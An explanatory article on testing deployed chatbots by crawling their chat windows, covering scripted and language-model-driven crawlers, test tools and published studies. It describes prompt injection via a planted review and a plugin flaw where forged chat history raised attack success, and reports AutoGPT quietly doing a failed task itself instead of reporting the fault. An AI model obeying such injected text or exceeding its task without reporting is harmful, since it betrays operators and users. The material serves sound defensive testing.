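# Using language models to crawl chat interfaces and find exploitable behaviour in chatbots

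## What does it mean to crawl a chat interface?

Crawling a chat interface means using a program to explore a chatbot through the same chat window its users type into, and to record how it behaves. Testers do this to find failures, such as a chatbot that quotes a wrong price or reveals another customer's address. The program may send messages that somebody wrote beforehand, or it may use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read each reply and choose the next message.

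The word "crawl" comes from web crawlers, the programs search engines use to collect pages. A web crawler starts with a list of a few addresses. It takes one off the list, opens the page, stores a copy, and adds any links it has not seen before to the list. It repeats this until the list is empty or time runs out. Real crawlers need extra rules, because one photo gallery can appear under dozens of addresses and an online calendar can keep linking to the next month forever. Still, each page contains the links to follow next, and opening an address again usually brings up the same page.

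### When the only control is a text box

Once a crawler has found and opened the chat window, which can be awkward in itself, a chat interface gives it little more than a text box and a send button. The crawler can enter any text, and nothing on the page lists the possible inputs, so it has to invent them instead of reading them off the page, as a web crawler would.

A chat interface's address doesn't show where the crawler is in a conversation, because it stays the same while the state of the conversation changes. The effect of a message depends on that state. For example, "yes" does little at the start of a conversation, but it cancels a flight if the chatbot has just asked whether to cancel one.

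The same message can also get different replies. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of one piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science from 0 to 100, opening a new chat for every run on the web. In October 2025, the web version of xAI's chatbot Grok 4 gave scores ranging from 10 to 92. Grok was an extreme case, and some other models gave the same score in every run. A crawler cannot predict how much a chatbot's replies will vary, so it cannot mark a message as "visited" after one reply.

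### Reset, send, read

Testing with access only to what a user can send and see is called black-box testing. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, reduce it to two operations on a chatbot A:

- reset(A) starts a fresh session.
- invoke(A, u) → r sends one message u and returns the visible reply r.

The tester sees only the conversation, not the chatbot's hidden instructions, logs, database, or the tools it calls in the background. A session is one fresh conversation. A turn is one message and its reply, and a trace is the recorded sequence of turns, ⟨(u₁, r₁), …, (uₘ, rₘ)⟩. The tester sets a limit on m, the number of turns.

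Conversation state is whatever the earlier turns have established that affects the next reply, such as a verified identity or a pending cancellation. The reply rᵢ therefore depends on the whole trace up to that point as well as on the message uᵢ. The tester cannot read the state directly and has to infer it from the replies. The crawler also cannot go back one step. To return to an interesting point, it has to reset the conversation and resend the earlier messages, and the chatbot may not respond as it did before.

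An airline might use a chatbot to manage bookings, much like the simulated one Lin and colleagues use. A customer gives a customer number and asks to cancel a flight. The chatbot lists three bookings and asks which one to cancel and why. Once the customer answers, the chatbot looks up the fare rules. If the booking doesn't qualify, the chatbot refuses and explains the policy. If it does, the chatbot names the booking, asks for confirmation, and cancels only after a "yes".

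That short exchange contains several workflow boundaries, points where a correct chatbot must check something before it proceeds: who the customer is, whether the fare allows cancellation, and whether the customer really wants to cancel. A tester wants to know what happens if the customer says "yes" before the chatbot has asked anything, or keeps pushing for a cancellation that the chatbot has just refused. The second test takes more than one message, because the crawler has to reach the refusal before it can push back.

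### Why a crawler has to choose

Trying every possible conversation is impractical, even if only five messages at each turn differ in a way that matters: the customer cooperates, gives a wrong detail, changes the subject, withdraws, or jumps ahead. Six turns would then allow 5⁶ = 15,625 different conversations. At one minute each, they would take about 260 hours, or nearly eleven days without a break. Ten turns would allow 9,765,625 conversations, which would take more than eighteen years at the same rate.

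The lack of a back button makes this worse, because the tester has to start every conversation from scratch, which takes 6 × 15,625 = 93,750 messages. Many of the conversations share their opening turns, so a tester who could save a conversation partway through and branch from there would need only 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530.

Live services also limit how quickly a user can send messages. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a program to query ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their web pages. They capped it at 150 queries every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering their bot detection. At that rate, 93,750 messages would take 1,875 hours, or about 78 days. Running each conversation five times, because replies vary, would take more than a year.

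A crawler therefore tries only a sample of the possible conversations. For three of their four simulated agents, Lin and colleagues allowed twelve exploratory sessions of at most six turns, fewer than one in a thousand of the conversations counted above. What the crawler finds depends on which twelve it picks.

### Two jobs, either of which a script can do

A chat crawler does two jobs that are easy to confuse. It chooses each message, and it operates the page by finding the text box, typing the message, waiting for the reply to finish and copying it. A fixed script, a language model or a person can do either job.

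Wang and colleagues used a script to type ready-made benchmark questions into the visible chat box, check the page twice a second for signs that the answer was complete, and save the page. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT handles a user who is sliding into delusion. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user and wrote each message in response to the last reply, while research assistants copied the text between Kimi K2 and the ChatGPT page for twenty turns at a time. Lin and colleagues also had a language model write the messages, but their test program sent them with the invoke operation instead of through a web page.

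A scripted crawler is a program whose messages and page actions are all fixed before the conversation begins. In an LLM-driven crawler, a language model chooses the next message, the next page action, or both, after reading what has happened so far. Which of these the model chooses matters when comparing how much the two kinds of crawler find. A model that steers conversations well gains nothing from also having to find the send button, and a crawler that can't find the button will record a missing reply that the chatbot didn't cause.

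### What the crawler is looking for

A robustness failure is wrong or unsafe behaviour under unusual, incomplete or hostile input. The table sorts such failures into five kinds. The cases on the right come from simulated customer-service agents, with invented customers and policies.

| Kind of failure | In the airline example | A case that Lin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | The chatbot invents a baggage fee | An airline agent quoted $100 for two bags, within a free allowance of six |
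| Skipped check | It cancels before the customer confirms | An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking at once, without asking for confirmation |
| Disclosure of data | It shows one customer's bookings to another | A banking agent read out a card's last four digits, expiry date and security code to a user who had just got all three wrong |
| Misuse of tools | It issues a refund that the fare rules forbid | A telecom agent sent a $150 payment request for a bill that was not overdue, against its policy |
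| Obedience to injected instructions | It follows a command that somebody planted in a document it retrieves | None among their examples |

The last kind, prompt injection, is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. If the airline's chatbot can look up hotel reviews, somebody could post a review that tells it to refund the customer's ticket, and a badly protected chatbot might do so. A user can also type such instructions directly into the chat box.

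These kinds of failure overlap, since cancelling a flight without confirmation both skips a check and misuses the cancellation tool. They also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Exploitable behaviour is a robustness failure that a user could trigger on purpose, for gain or to cause harm. The banking agent that corrected a stranger's guesses about a card clearly qualifies. A retail agent in the same tests told a customer that a more expensive kettle would cost $7.01 extra when the difference was $8.01, and then charged the right amount. That fault is worth fixing, but it is hard to see how a user could exploit it.

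Crawling can't detect some faults. For example, if a tool changes the amount of a refund and the chatbot's reply looks normal, the change won't appear in any trace.

### Why test the deployed chatbot and not just its model

Crawling the chat interface tests the deployed chatbot, which includes the model and its hidden instructions, tools, retrieved documents and filters. Lin and colleagues point out that a change to any of these can break a workflow at the next release. A tester could instead send the same messages straight to the underlying model through its application programming interface (API), the channel that model companies offer to other people's software. That is faster and cheaper, and most published evaluations of language models work this way, but it leaves out the rest of the system. For example, the airline's rule about confirmation may be in the instructions or in the code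 around the cancellation tool, so testing the model alone would not test that rule. An outsider testing an airline's chatbot can usually reach it only through the chat window.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are a harder test of this argument, because they look like little more than a model behind a web page. Wang and colleagues compared seven such systems from three providers between March and May 2026. They sent identical prompts through both the API and the web interface, five times each. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard question sets) on reasoning, factual knowledge, social bias and flattery. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the web interface.

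Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the interface on a benchmark of moral flattery, which tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 2.5 points better in the interface on a test of social bias.

The researchers controlled the comparison carefully, using accounts with the same subscription and settings within each provider. They turned off memory, personalisation, web search and other tools, but Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they asked Gemini in the prompt not to search. The program sent each question to all the systems within seconds, so that an update between runs could not explain a difference in the answers, and the researchers scored both sets of answers the same way. According to the main text, every question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix,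 later questions in one benchmark included conversation history. This contradiction probably matters little, because accuracy changed by less than a point when the researchers reran the benchmark on two systems with a new chat for each question.

They also tried to make the API behave like the interface. For five systems they added publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap. Changing the models' sampling settings did not help either.

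The main limitation is that providers do not reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window. Wang and colleagues matched each interface to the closest API model they could identify from names and documentation, so some of the 3.4 points may come from comparing two slightly different models. This hardly matters for testing a product, since users get whichever model the interface runs. A more serious limitation here is that the benchmarks consist of isolated questions, so they cannot show whether a chatbot skips a check on the fifth turn of a conversation.

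Kirgis and colleagues tested 56 long conversations and found larger differences. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the interface. The exact ratios are unreliable because there were only fourteen conversations for each combination of model and channel. Kirgis and colleagues also reached the API through a reseller, OpenRouter, which may have affected the results. Scarso and colleagues dropped OpenRouter from their study after its scores differed from those of direct connections by up to 10 points out of 100.

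Testers can't estimate a chat interface's score by applying a standard correction to the API score, because Scarso and colleagues also found that the interface scored higher than the API for some models and lower for others. The gap also changes over time. Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92, then from 70 to 75 two weeks later, with no announced change of version, while its API average stayed at 24.8. A tester who watched only the API would have missed the change, and one who had crawled the web version in October would have had an out-of-date record by mid-November.

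## How does a crawler find and operate a chat box on a web page?

To test a chatbot, a crawler has to find it on the page, open its window, get past any consent or email form, type a message and send it. Then it has to wait for the whole reply, copy it, and eventually start again with a clean session. Either a person inspects the page beforehand and specifies what the program should click, or a language model identifies the controls from the page itself.

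### Finding a chatbot that works

Many small websites install a chatbot as a plugin instead of building one. The plugin usually leaves a trace in the page's HTML, such as a file path containing the plugin's name. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of 17 plugins, seven made for WordPress and ten that run on any site. The archive's August 2024 edition covered 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them had one of the plugins. By April 2025 that number had grown to 17,474.

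A marker only proves that somebody once installed the plugin. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites from their list to see what was there.

| Check | Sites that passed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The site is online | 195 |
| The HTML still contains the marker | 180 |
| A chatbot is visible | 162 |
| The chatbot answers | 125 |

Of the 37 chatbots that were visible but didn't work, 30 ran on WordPress plugins, which leave the site's owner to pay the model company directly. In 13 of those cases, the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. Only 39 of the 69 visible WordPress chatbots worked, compared with 86 of 93 for the other plugins, whose makers manage access to the model themselves. A crawler that counts every missing answer as a robustness failure would therefore include chatbots that had only run out of quota.

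Searching for markers also misses many chatbots. The study left out larger commercial products such as Zendesk and Intercom, and website builders such as Wix often put an AI chatbot inside a general chat feature, where the HTML doesn't show that it's there.

Kaya and colleagues explain that generic scripts for opening any site and trying its chatbot break because chatbot plugins share no stable interface. Some plugins exchange messages through ordinary web requests and others through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open. They load at different moments, and some require consent or an email address first. Their behaviour also changes with the version and the site's settings, and a single plugin can appear in several page layouts. The chat box often sits in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the visible one, so a script that searches only the outer page won't find it. The researchers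 automated the check for three popular plugins, which covered about 70% of their list, but each additional plugin would have needed its own engineering.

### Telling a script where the controls are

A tester who has only one site to test can avoid this problem by describing its chat window by hand. In Rapid7's *Scan LLMs for Vulnerabilities*, the set-up guide for a commercial web security scanner, a person looks up the chatbot's controls in the browser's developer tools and copies their selectors. A selector is a short pattern that picks out an element of a page, for example by its type, name or class. For the airline's chatbot, the settings might look like this:

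| Setting | What it points to | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Open UI selector | The button that opens the chat window | `#chat-launcher` |
| Prompt input selector | The text field | `textarea[name="message"]` |
| Submit button selector | The send button | `button.send` |
| Response output selector | The place where replies appear | `.bot-message` |

The person also enters the page's address and a first message to send. After that, the scanner can deliver its attack messages without further help. Rapid7 uses language models to analyse the results, but not to find the send button.

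Selectors are fast and take little compute, but they break easily. If the airline's web team renames the class `send` to `submit`, the scanner can no longer send anything. Rapid7 also lets the tester identify most controls by their visible text or accessibility label. This still works if class names change, but it fails if the site is translated into French.

Some chatbots need several clicks before the text field appears. For these, the tester can record a macro, a file that stores a sequence of actions for the scanner to replay. While recording, the tester opens the chat, clicks through the opening questions and types the placeholder R7-PROMPT into the message field to mark where the scanner should insert its own messages. A macro can work alone or with selectors.

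Testers who write code have similar options. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking AI systems, has a *Playwright Target*, for which the tester writes a function that opens the page, enters the message and reads the reply. Promptfoo, another testing tool, has a *Browser Provider* that takes a list of steps instead. The tester can set a step to run only on the first turn, such as dismissing a cookie banner, and can keep the page open to continue the conversation. In that case, Promptfoo runs one test at a time because the page holds only one conversation.

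Rapid7 can also test a chatbot through the site's API instead of the page. The tester uploads a description of the API and tags the address that handles chat messages. This method doesn't need selectors, but it also doesn't test whatever the page does to a message or reply.

### Logging in, typing and sending

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) studied what five commercial chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) remember about a user from one session to the next. The providers' APIs don't include that memory, so they ran a scripted crawler on the chatbots' web pages using Selenium, a library for controlling a browser from a program.

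A person had 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour, to log in to each test account manually, solve any CAPTCHAs and enter the security codes. The crawler then reused the saved cookies and ran unattended. The researchers had planned to include Grok but dropped it because its bot detection kept interfering.

All five crawlers followed the same workflow, with changes where a platform needed them. Replika's text field doesn't accept text that a program inserts directly, so the crawler typed each message one character at a time. The crawler recorded a turn only after checking that its message had appeared in the conversation on the page, so that an unsent message wouldn't count as a missing reply.

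The audit collected about 3,800 sessions, with about 65,000 turns in total, in roughly 400 hours, or about 22 seconds per turn. At that rate, a six-turn conversation takes more than two minutes, not the one minute allowed in the previous section's airline calculation. The work was spread over two months, mainly because free accounts have usage limits.

### Knowing when a reply has finished

Most chatbots stream their replies, so the text appears on the page gradually. If the crawler copies a reply before it is complete, it can misread what the chatbot said. Suppose an airline's chatbot writes "I'll cancel your flight to Boston once you confirm." If the crawler copies only the text up to "Boston", it will mistake the reply for a cancellation without confirmation and report a false alarm.

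The simplest way to wait for a reply is a fixed pause. The example in Promptfoo's documentation types the message, waits five seconds and copies the last chatbot message on the page. If the chatbot takes more than five seconds to start replying, the crawler copies the previous reply and records it as the answer to the new message. A longer pause makes this less likely but slows down every turn.

A crawler can also wait for a change on the page. Playwright, another browser-control library, has a command that waits until given text appears or disappears. This works well when the chat window shows something like "Typing…" until the reply is complete, but the tester has to know the exact words.

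To tell when Gemini had finished replying, Jarin and colleagues' crawler read the reply up to five times and stopped when two consecutive readings matched. This works for both short and long replies, but a pause can look like the end of the reply. For example, a chatbot might write "Let me check the fare rules" and then add nothing for several seconds while it looks them up. On pages that disable the send button during a reply, the crawler can guard against this by also waiting for the button to become active again.

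There is little evidence on how often late-arriving text spoils a test. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a web-testing agent that failed in 7% of 176 scenarios on a shop, a business dashboard, a content management system and a banking portal. Content that arrived over a WebSocket at a moment the agent could not predict caused 42% of those failures, which is only about five scenarios. Three of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied stream their replies over a WebSocket, so they could cause the same problem, but these figures don't show how often.

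### Starting again with a clean session

Clicking "New chat" empties the window, but the chatbot may still have information from earlier sessions. Jarin and colleagues gave their test accounts invented personal details, then deleted the chat history and saved memories and waited 48 hours. All five chatbots still disclosed some of the details. The researchers had chosen unlikely values, so the chatbots probably didn't guess them. A crawler that runs hundreds of sessions from one account therefore can't assume the sessions are independent.

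A shop's chat widget often works without a user account, but it may still store the conversation. Kaya and colleagues found that three plugins tie the conversation to the open WebSocket connection, eight keep some or all of it in the visitor's browser, and the other six store it on a server. To reset the conversation, a crawler may have to close the connection, clear the browser's storage or obtain a new session identifier, depending on the plugin. The tester can check whether the reset worked by mentioning an invented order number in one session and asking for it in the next.

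### Letting a language model operate the page

A browser agent is a language model connected to a browser. A program gives the model a description of the current page, the model picks one action, such as clicking a button, and the program carries it out. The model then gets the updated page and picks the next action. Nobody has to write selectors, and an unexpected cookie banner doesn't have to stop the crawler, because the model can read and close it.

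The crawler can describe the page to the model as text. Playwright's version for agents lists the elements on the page with their type, label and a short reference such as "e9", and the model asks for a click on e9. This works best when the page labels its controls properly, which many chatbot pages don't do. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025) audited 106 chatbots and found at least one critical accessibility problem in over 80% of them. Almost 45% of the problems came from missing page structure or wrong ARIA roles, the hidden tags that identify elements to screen readers. The audit didn't test crawlers, but a model that reads the page as text depends on much of the same information as a screen reader.

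Alternatively, the model looks at a screenshot and the program moves the mouse and presses the keys, so hidden labels don't matter. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, agents that worked through the browser completed more tasks but were generally slower than those that worked from the screen.

A browser agent may still need some preparation for each site. Mentat Lab's *Browser*, a component for testing healthcare chatbots, uses a commercial browser agent to operate chat widgets. It relies on a file of instructions for each product, and its makers strongly recommend using a saved browser profile to stay logged in.

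### How well do browser agents do on chat windows?

The closest measurement comes from *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a program that tests AI products through the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. Some of its language-model components design the test and prepare the data, one operates the product, and others examine what happened. The operating component checks whether the text it typed has appeared on the screen. If it hasn't, the component selects the text field and tries again. It finds buttons by the words on them and saves a screenshot whenever the screen changes.

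One of the five products was an open-source chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and staff records. The researchers ran 29 tests on its web page with each of three methods and counted how often the intended message reached the chatbot:

| Method | Messages delivered |
|---|---|
| SpecOps | 29 of 29 |
| A script that a language model wrote in advance | 17 of 29 |
| AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent | 1 of 29 |

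AutoGPT was also an agent, so putting a language model in charge wasn't enough. It sometimes waited longer and longer for buttons that didn't exist instead of looking at the page again. It also confused testing a product with doing the product's job. When another of the five products failed to back up a folder, AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself and never reported the fault. A chat crawler could make the same mistake by using the cancellation form elsewhere on the site after the airline's chatbot failed to cancel a flight. AutoGPT was at a disadvantage, though, because it couldn't process images and had to work from written descriptions of the screenshots that the researchers had prepared.

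The 17 of 29 result is weak evidence about scripts written by people, because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, wrote each script without a chance to run it and correct the mistakes. A person setting up Rapid7's scanner would notice a wrong selector on the first attempt and fix it.

The perfect score for SpecOps also comes from easy conditions. The chatbot ran on the researchers' own server, so the agent didn't have to deal with bot detection or another site's cookie banner. Even 29 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of around 90%.

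The methods also differed in how many faults they found. SpecOps reported 23 real faults in this chatbot and 6 false ones. The scripts found none, and people who reviewed the 17 conversations in which a script had delivered its message saw none either. Each method had designed its own tests, so the scripts' questions may have been easier for the chatbot.

No published study seems to measure how often browser agents succeed on a varied sample of chat widgets on live websites. Results from other web tasks suggest that success depends heavily on the choice of model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six agents on ten sites, including mail, shopping and housing sites. Depending on the site, Anthropic's agent completed 78% to 93% of the tasks, while another agent, UI-TARS, completed 9% to 71%.

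### What the agent costs

On the HR chatbot, each SpecOps test cost $0.20 and took 221 seconds. A thousand such tests would cost $200 and take about 61 hours if run one after another. The average over all five products was higher, at $0.73 and just under eight minutes. These figures include designing the test and judging the result, so they overstate the cost and time of operating the page alone. A longer conversation would need more calls to the model, though.

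An agent on a live site can waste a lot of time without finishing its task. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 of 153 runs. Newer models may do better, but a chat crawler still needs a time limit and a separate label for runs where the agent gave up.

An agent's runs are also harder to repeat than a script's. A script performs the same clicks until the page changes, whereas an agent may take a different route each time. If a fault disappears when the test is repeated, the tester has to work out whether the chatbot or the crawler behaved differently. Network and server errors make this worse. *WAREX* (2025) added network errors to existing web-agent benchmarks, and the success rate on one of them, WebArena, dropped from 12.4% to 3.7%. On another benchmark, the agent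 responded to server errors by going to Google and continuing from there. That may work for a search task, but a chat crawler that did the same would lose its conversation.

A tester can avoid much of this by using the agent only once per site. The controls of a chat window rarely move during a conversation, so the agent can find them on the first visit, a person can check them, and a script can do the typing after that. The tester needs the agent again only when a selector stops working.

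### A flaw that the chat window doesn't show

A crawler can only do what the chat window allows, even if it operates the page perfectly. Kaya and colleagues found a serious flaw outside the chat window, in the network traffic between the browser and the chatbot.

A language model needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation. The eight plugins that keep these messages in the browser send some or all of them with each new message, and at the time of the study the plugins didn't check whether anyone had changed them. About 8,000 websites used one of the eight plugins. A visitor who altered the request could insert fake chatbot messages and, in seven of the plugins, fake instructions from the site's owner.

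Model companies train their models to give the owner's instructions more weight than a visitor's, and the forged messages bypassed that protection. According to the researchers, this made attacks three to eight times as effective. In one experiment, they tried to get a simulated sales assistant for water bottles to write code. When the owner's instructions were loosely worded, the attack succeeded in 10% of runs when sent as an ordinary user message and in 59% when disguised as an earlier message from the chatbot. Stricter instructions reduced these figures to 0% and 38%.

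A crawler that types into the chat box can only send user messages, so it could miss the flaw even after thousands of conversations with one of these chatbots. Finding the flaw requires inspecting the requests themselves.

The researchers informed the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most widely used plugin had moved the conversation history to its server, where visitors can't edit it, and had tightened its default instructions. Another maker said some of its plugin's features depend on changing earlier messages. That plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. For plugins that must keep the history in the browser, Kaya and colleagues suggest that the server digitally sign every genuine message and reject any message without a valid signature.

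## What can a fixed script of messages find?

A tester scripting a crawler for a single chatbot can write whole test conversations, including the replies the chatbot should give. To cover many chatbots, a tester can send them all the same list of general questions, such as "What can you do?"

### A test for the airline chatbot

Botium is an open-source tool for running test conversations. A Botium test can be a plain text file that alternates between the messages to send and the replies to expect. For the airline's chatbot, it might contain these four turns:

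| Turn | Message to send | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I want to cancel a flight | What is your customer number? |
| 2 | 48213 | You have three bookings. Which one do you want to cancel, and why? |
| 3 | The one to Boston, because I'm ill | Your fare allows that. Shall I cancel your flight to Boston? |
| 4 | Yes | I have cancelled your flight to Boston. |

A fixed script can detect a skipped check. If the chatbot cancels the flight at turn 3 without asking for confirmation, its reply doesn't match the expected one and the test fails.

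The test can also fail when nothing is wrong. Suppose the chatbot asks "Would you like me to cancel your Boston flight?" at turn 3, which doesn't match the wording the script expects. A customer wouldn't notice the difference, but according to Botium's *Testing Conversational AI*, one unexpected reply fails the whole test.

To prevent this, the tester can list several acceptable wordings, or put an asterisk in the expected reply to stand for any text. But a loose pattern can miss real failures. At turn 4, `*cancelled*` would accept both "I have cancelled your flight" and "I have not cancelled your flight".

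An extra question is harder to deal with. If the airline adds a security check, the chatbot will ask for a date of birth at turn 2, and the test will stop there. The tester could leave the expected reply for that turn blank so that Botium accepts anything, but the script would then answer the date-of-birth question with "The one to Boston, because I'm ill", and the conversation would probably never reach the confirmation step.

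Customers also phrase their requests in different ways, so the tester can list alternatives for each message. By default, Botium tries every combination. Six wordings for each of the four messages would produce 6⁴ = 1,296 conversations. Botium's *User Manual* describes a setting that picks wordings at random instead.

Botium can operate a web page with selectors, much like Rapid7's scanner, but its makers recommend testing most conversations through the API. They estimate that a medium-sized chatbot needs more than 100,000 user phrasings. Jarin and colleagues' crawler took 22 seconds per turn on commercial chatbots. At that rate, 100,000 messages would take about 25 days.

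### Generating the conversations

Several tools generate test conversations from a chatbot's design files. They work with platforms such as Google's Dialogflow and the open-source Rasa, where a designer defines intents (things a user might want to do), example phrases for each, and how the chatbot should respond. The tools need these files, so outsiders usually can't run them, but the messages they generate can be sent through an ordinary chat window.

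Botium combines the example phrases and prepared replies into test conversations without running the chatbot. *Testing Chatbots with Charm* (Bravo-Santos, Guerra and de Lara, 2020) introduces Charm, which varies the user's sentences in Botium's tests, for instance by swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back. CTG (Chatbot Test Generator) also starts from Botium's tests, but it sends the messages to the running chatbot and saves the actual replies as the expected ones. CTG's tests can therefore detect that a chatbot has changed, but they miss errors already present in the saved replies, such as a wrong baggage fee.

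Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), who built CTG, compared the three tools in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*. They ran every generated test 15 times on seven chatbots and inspected the failures by hand. They counted a test as correct if it ran reliably, its conversation made sense, and its expected replies were right.

| Tool | Tests generated | Correct, all tests together | Correct, average of the seven chatbots |
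|---|---|---|---|
| Botium | 525 | 61% | 74% |
| Charm | 106 | 82% | 83% |
| CTG | 546 | 95% | 88% |

The last column, calculated here from the results for each chatbot, shows a smaller gap between the tools. A shop chatbot and a hotel chatbot account for 429 of CTG's 546 tests, so they dominate the overall figure. On the hotel chatbot, 80% of Botium's tests were wrong, compared with 4% of CTG's. But CTG did worse than both other tools on a weather chatbot and an appointment scheduler.

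Some of the wrong tests failed for the same reasons as the airline example. One passed only if the hotel chatbot greeted the user with "Hi", but the chatbot sometimes said "Good day". Botium generated another for a currency converter. It opened with "now into Euros" without first giving an amount, and the chatbot replied that the request was invalid.

Other tests failed because an earlier test had changed something. The airline test would have this problem on its second run, since the customer would no longer have a Boston flight to cancel. CTG restores the original state between tests, using a clean-up routine that the tester supplies. This requires access to the systems behind the chatbot, such as its calendar.

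Botium also has a crawler, which its makers compare to a web crawler. It starts with "hello" and "help", then clicks every button the chatbot offers, to a depth of five steps by default, and saves each path as a test. It reads the replies only to find buttons. If a reply has none, the crawler can prompt a person for a message and reuse it in later runs. On a chatbot with only a text box, a person would have to supply nearly every message after the opening one.

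### Planting faults to see what the tests catch

A test can run reliably and still miss faults. Researchers use mutation testing to measure how many faults a set of tests catches. They make many copies of a chatbot, plant one fault in each and run the tests on every copy. A fault counts as caught if at least one test fails. The researchers leave out changes that turn out not to affect the chatbot's behaviour.

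Urrico, Clerissi and Mariani (2024) built a tool for this, described in *MutaBot*, which plants 24 kinds of fault in Dialogflow chatbots. Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues (2025) extended it to Rasa in *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, and Rapisarda and colleagues used it in their comparison of the three generators. All three studies tested Botium:

| Study | Chatbots | Kinds of fault | Faults that Botium caught |
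|---|---|---|---|
| Urrico and colleagues | 3 on Dialogflow | 24 | 28% to 37%, depending on the chatbot |
| Rapisarda and colleagues | 7 on Dialogflow | 7 | 47% overall |
| Clerissi and colleagues | 3 on Rasa | 11 | 43% to 77%, depending on the chatbot |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies planted different faults. A missing intent, for example, is fairly easy to catch because the chatbot stops understanding a whole type of request. *Mutation Testing for Task-Oriented Chatbots*, a separate project, used its own set of faults. Clerissi and colleagues report that Botium caught an average of 46% of them in Rasa chatbots.

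In the comparison of generators, CTG caught 55 of the 97 planted faults, Botium 46 and Charm 44. Charm had a fifth as many tests as Botium, so most of Botium's extra tests added little. Many differed only in wording, for example "Convert 10 Pounds to Dollars" and "How much is 10 Pounds in Dollars?"

In the first MutaBot study, Botium caught none of the 17 faults that affected the details a chatbot collects from its user. Some of these faults delete the question that asks for a detail, or make a required detail optional. In the airline's chatbot, such a fault could let somebody cancel a flight without giving a customer number. Botium caught only 3 of the 10 faults that changed the order of a conversation, because the conversations it generated were often too short to reach the fault.

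The Rasa experiment shows two ways that tests can miss faults. In a rock-paper-scissors game, the researchers removed the part that stores the player's choice. The player said "Paper" and the chatbot answered "You chose None", but the test still passed because Botium checked only that the chatbot recognised the right intent. Better checking would have caught this fault. In a food-ordering chatbot, the researchers removed the question about the delivery address. Botium missed this because none of its conversations took the home-delivery route that led to the question, so the tests needed different messages to catch it.

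Generated tests also rarely trigger the fallback reply, the stock answer a chatbot gives when it hasn't understood a message. The example phrases in the design files are mostly sensible requests, so the tests are too. To look for robustness failures, a tester can add incomplete and confusing messages by hand.

All these results come from small experiments with artificial faults. *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) notes that studies in this field typically use a few chatbots, sometimes one and rarely as many as ten. Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues plan to run five testing tools on 45 chatbots, three times as many as the largest study so far (*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, 2026). Their plan was on the programme of a software engineering conference in April 2026, but they do not seem to have published results by early October.

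The study left out chatbots that use a language model to write their replies, so even those results won't apply directly to them. Such chatbots can word the same correct answer differently each time, so tests that compare exact text would probably produce more false alarms. These chatbots may also have no list of intents from which to generate tests.

### The same questions on 170 websites

Testers don't need a chatbot's design files to ask it a list of general questions. Botium's makers share a collection of common conversations, such as asking for a joke or to speak to a human, which testers can run on most chatbots after a little configuration.

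The internet security company Akamai used fixed questions to find out how much public chatbots reveal about themselves. It tested assistants on more than 170 hosts from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. All the assistants came from specialist chatbot vendors, and Akamai expected them to be better protected than custom-built ones. The researchers sent simple, single questions and didn't try to extract secrets or override the chatbots' instructions. They sent some questions to only part of the sample.

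| What the question asked about | Prompts that "succeeded" | What the answers said |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Supported tasks, products and examples |
| What it isn't allowed to do | 40% | Often types of forbidden request, such as legal advice |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether it takes in content from systems such as support tickets | 56% | 37% of the answers said yes |
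| Whether it can act through connected tools | 45% | 24% of the answers said yes |
| Whether it can access private or confidential data | 73% | None said yes |

Akamai doesn't formally define success, but the last row suggests that any real answer counted, even a denial. For the question about tools, 45% of replies were successes, but only 24% of those, or about 11% of all replies to the question, said the assistant had tools.

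The answers could also be false. Akamai's researchers looked more closely at some of the assistants that denied having private data, and found that these assistants would need such data for the tasks they claimed to perform. A chatbot can also claim to have a tool that it lacks, so a tester would have to get the chatbot to use the tool to confirm the claim.

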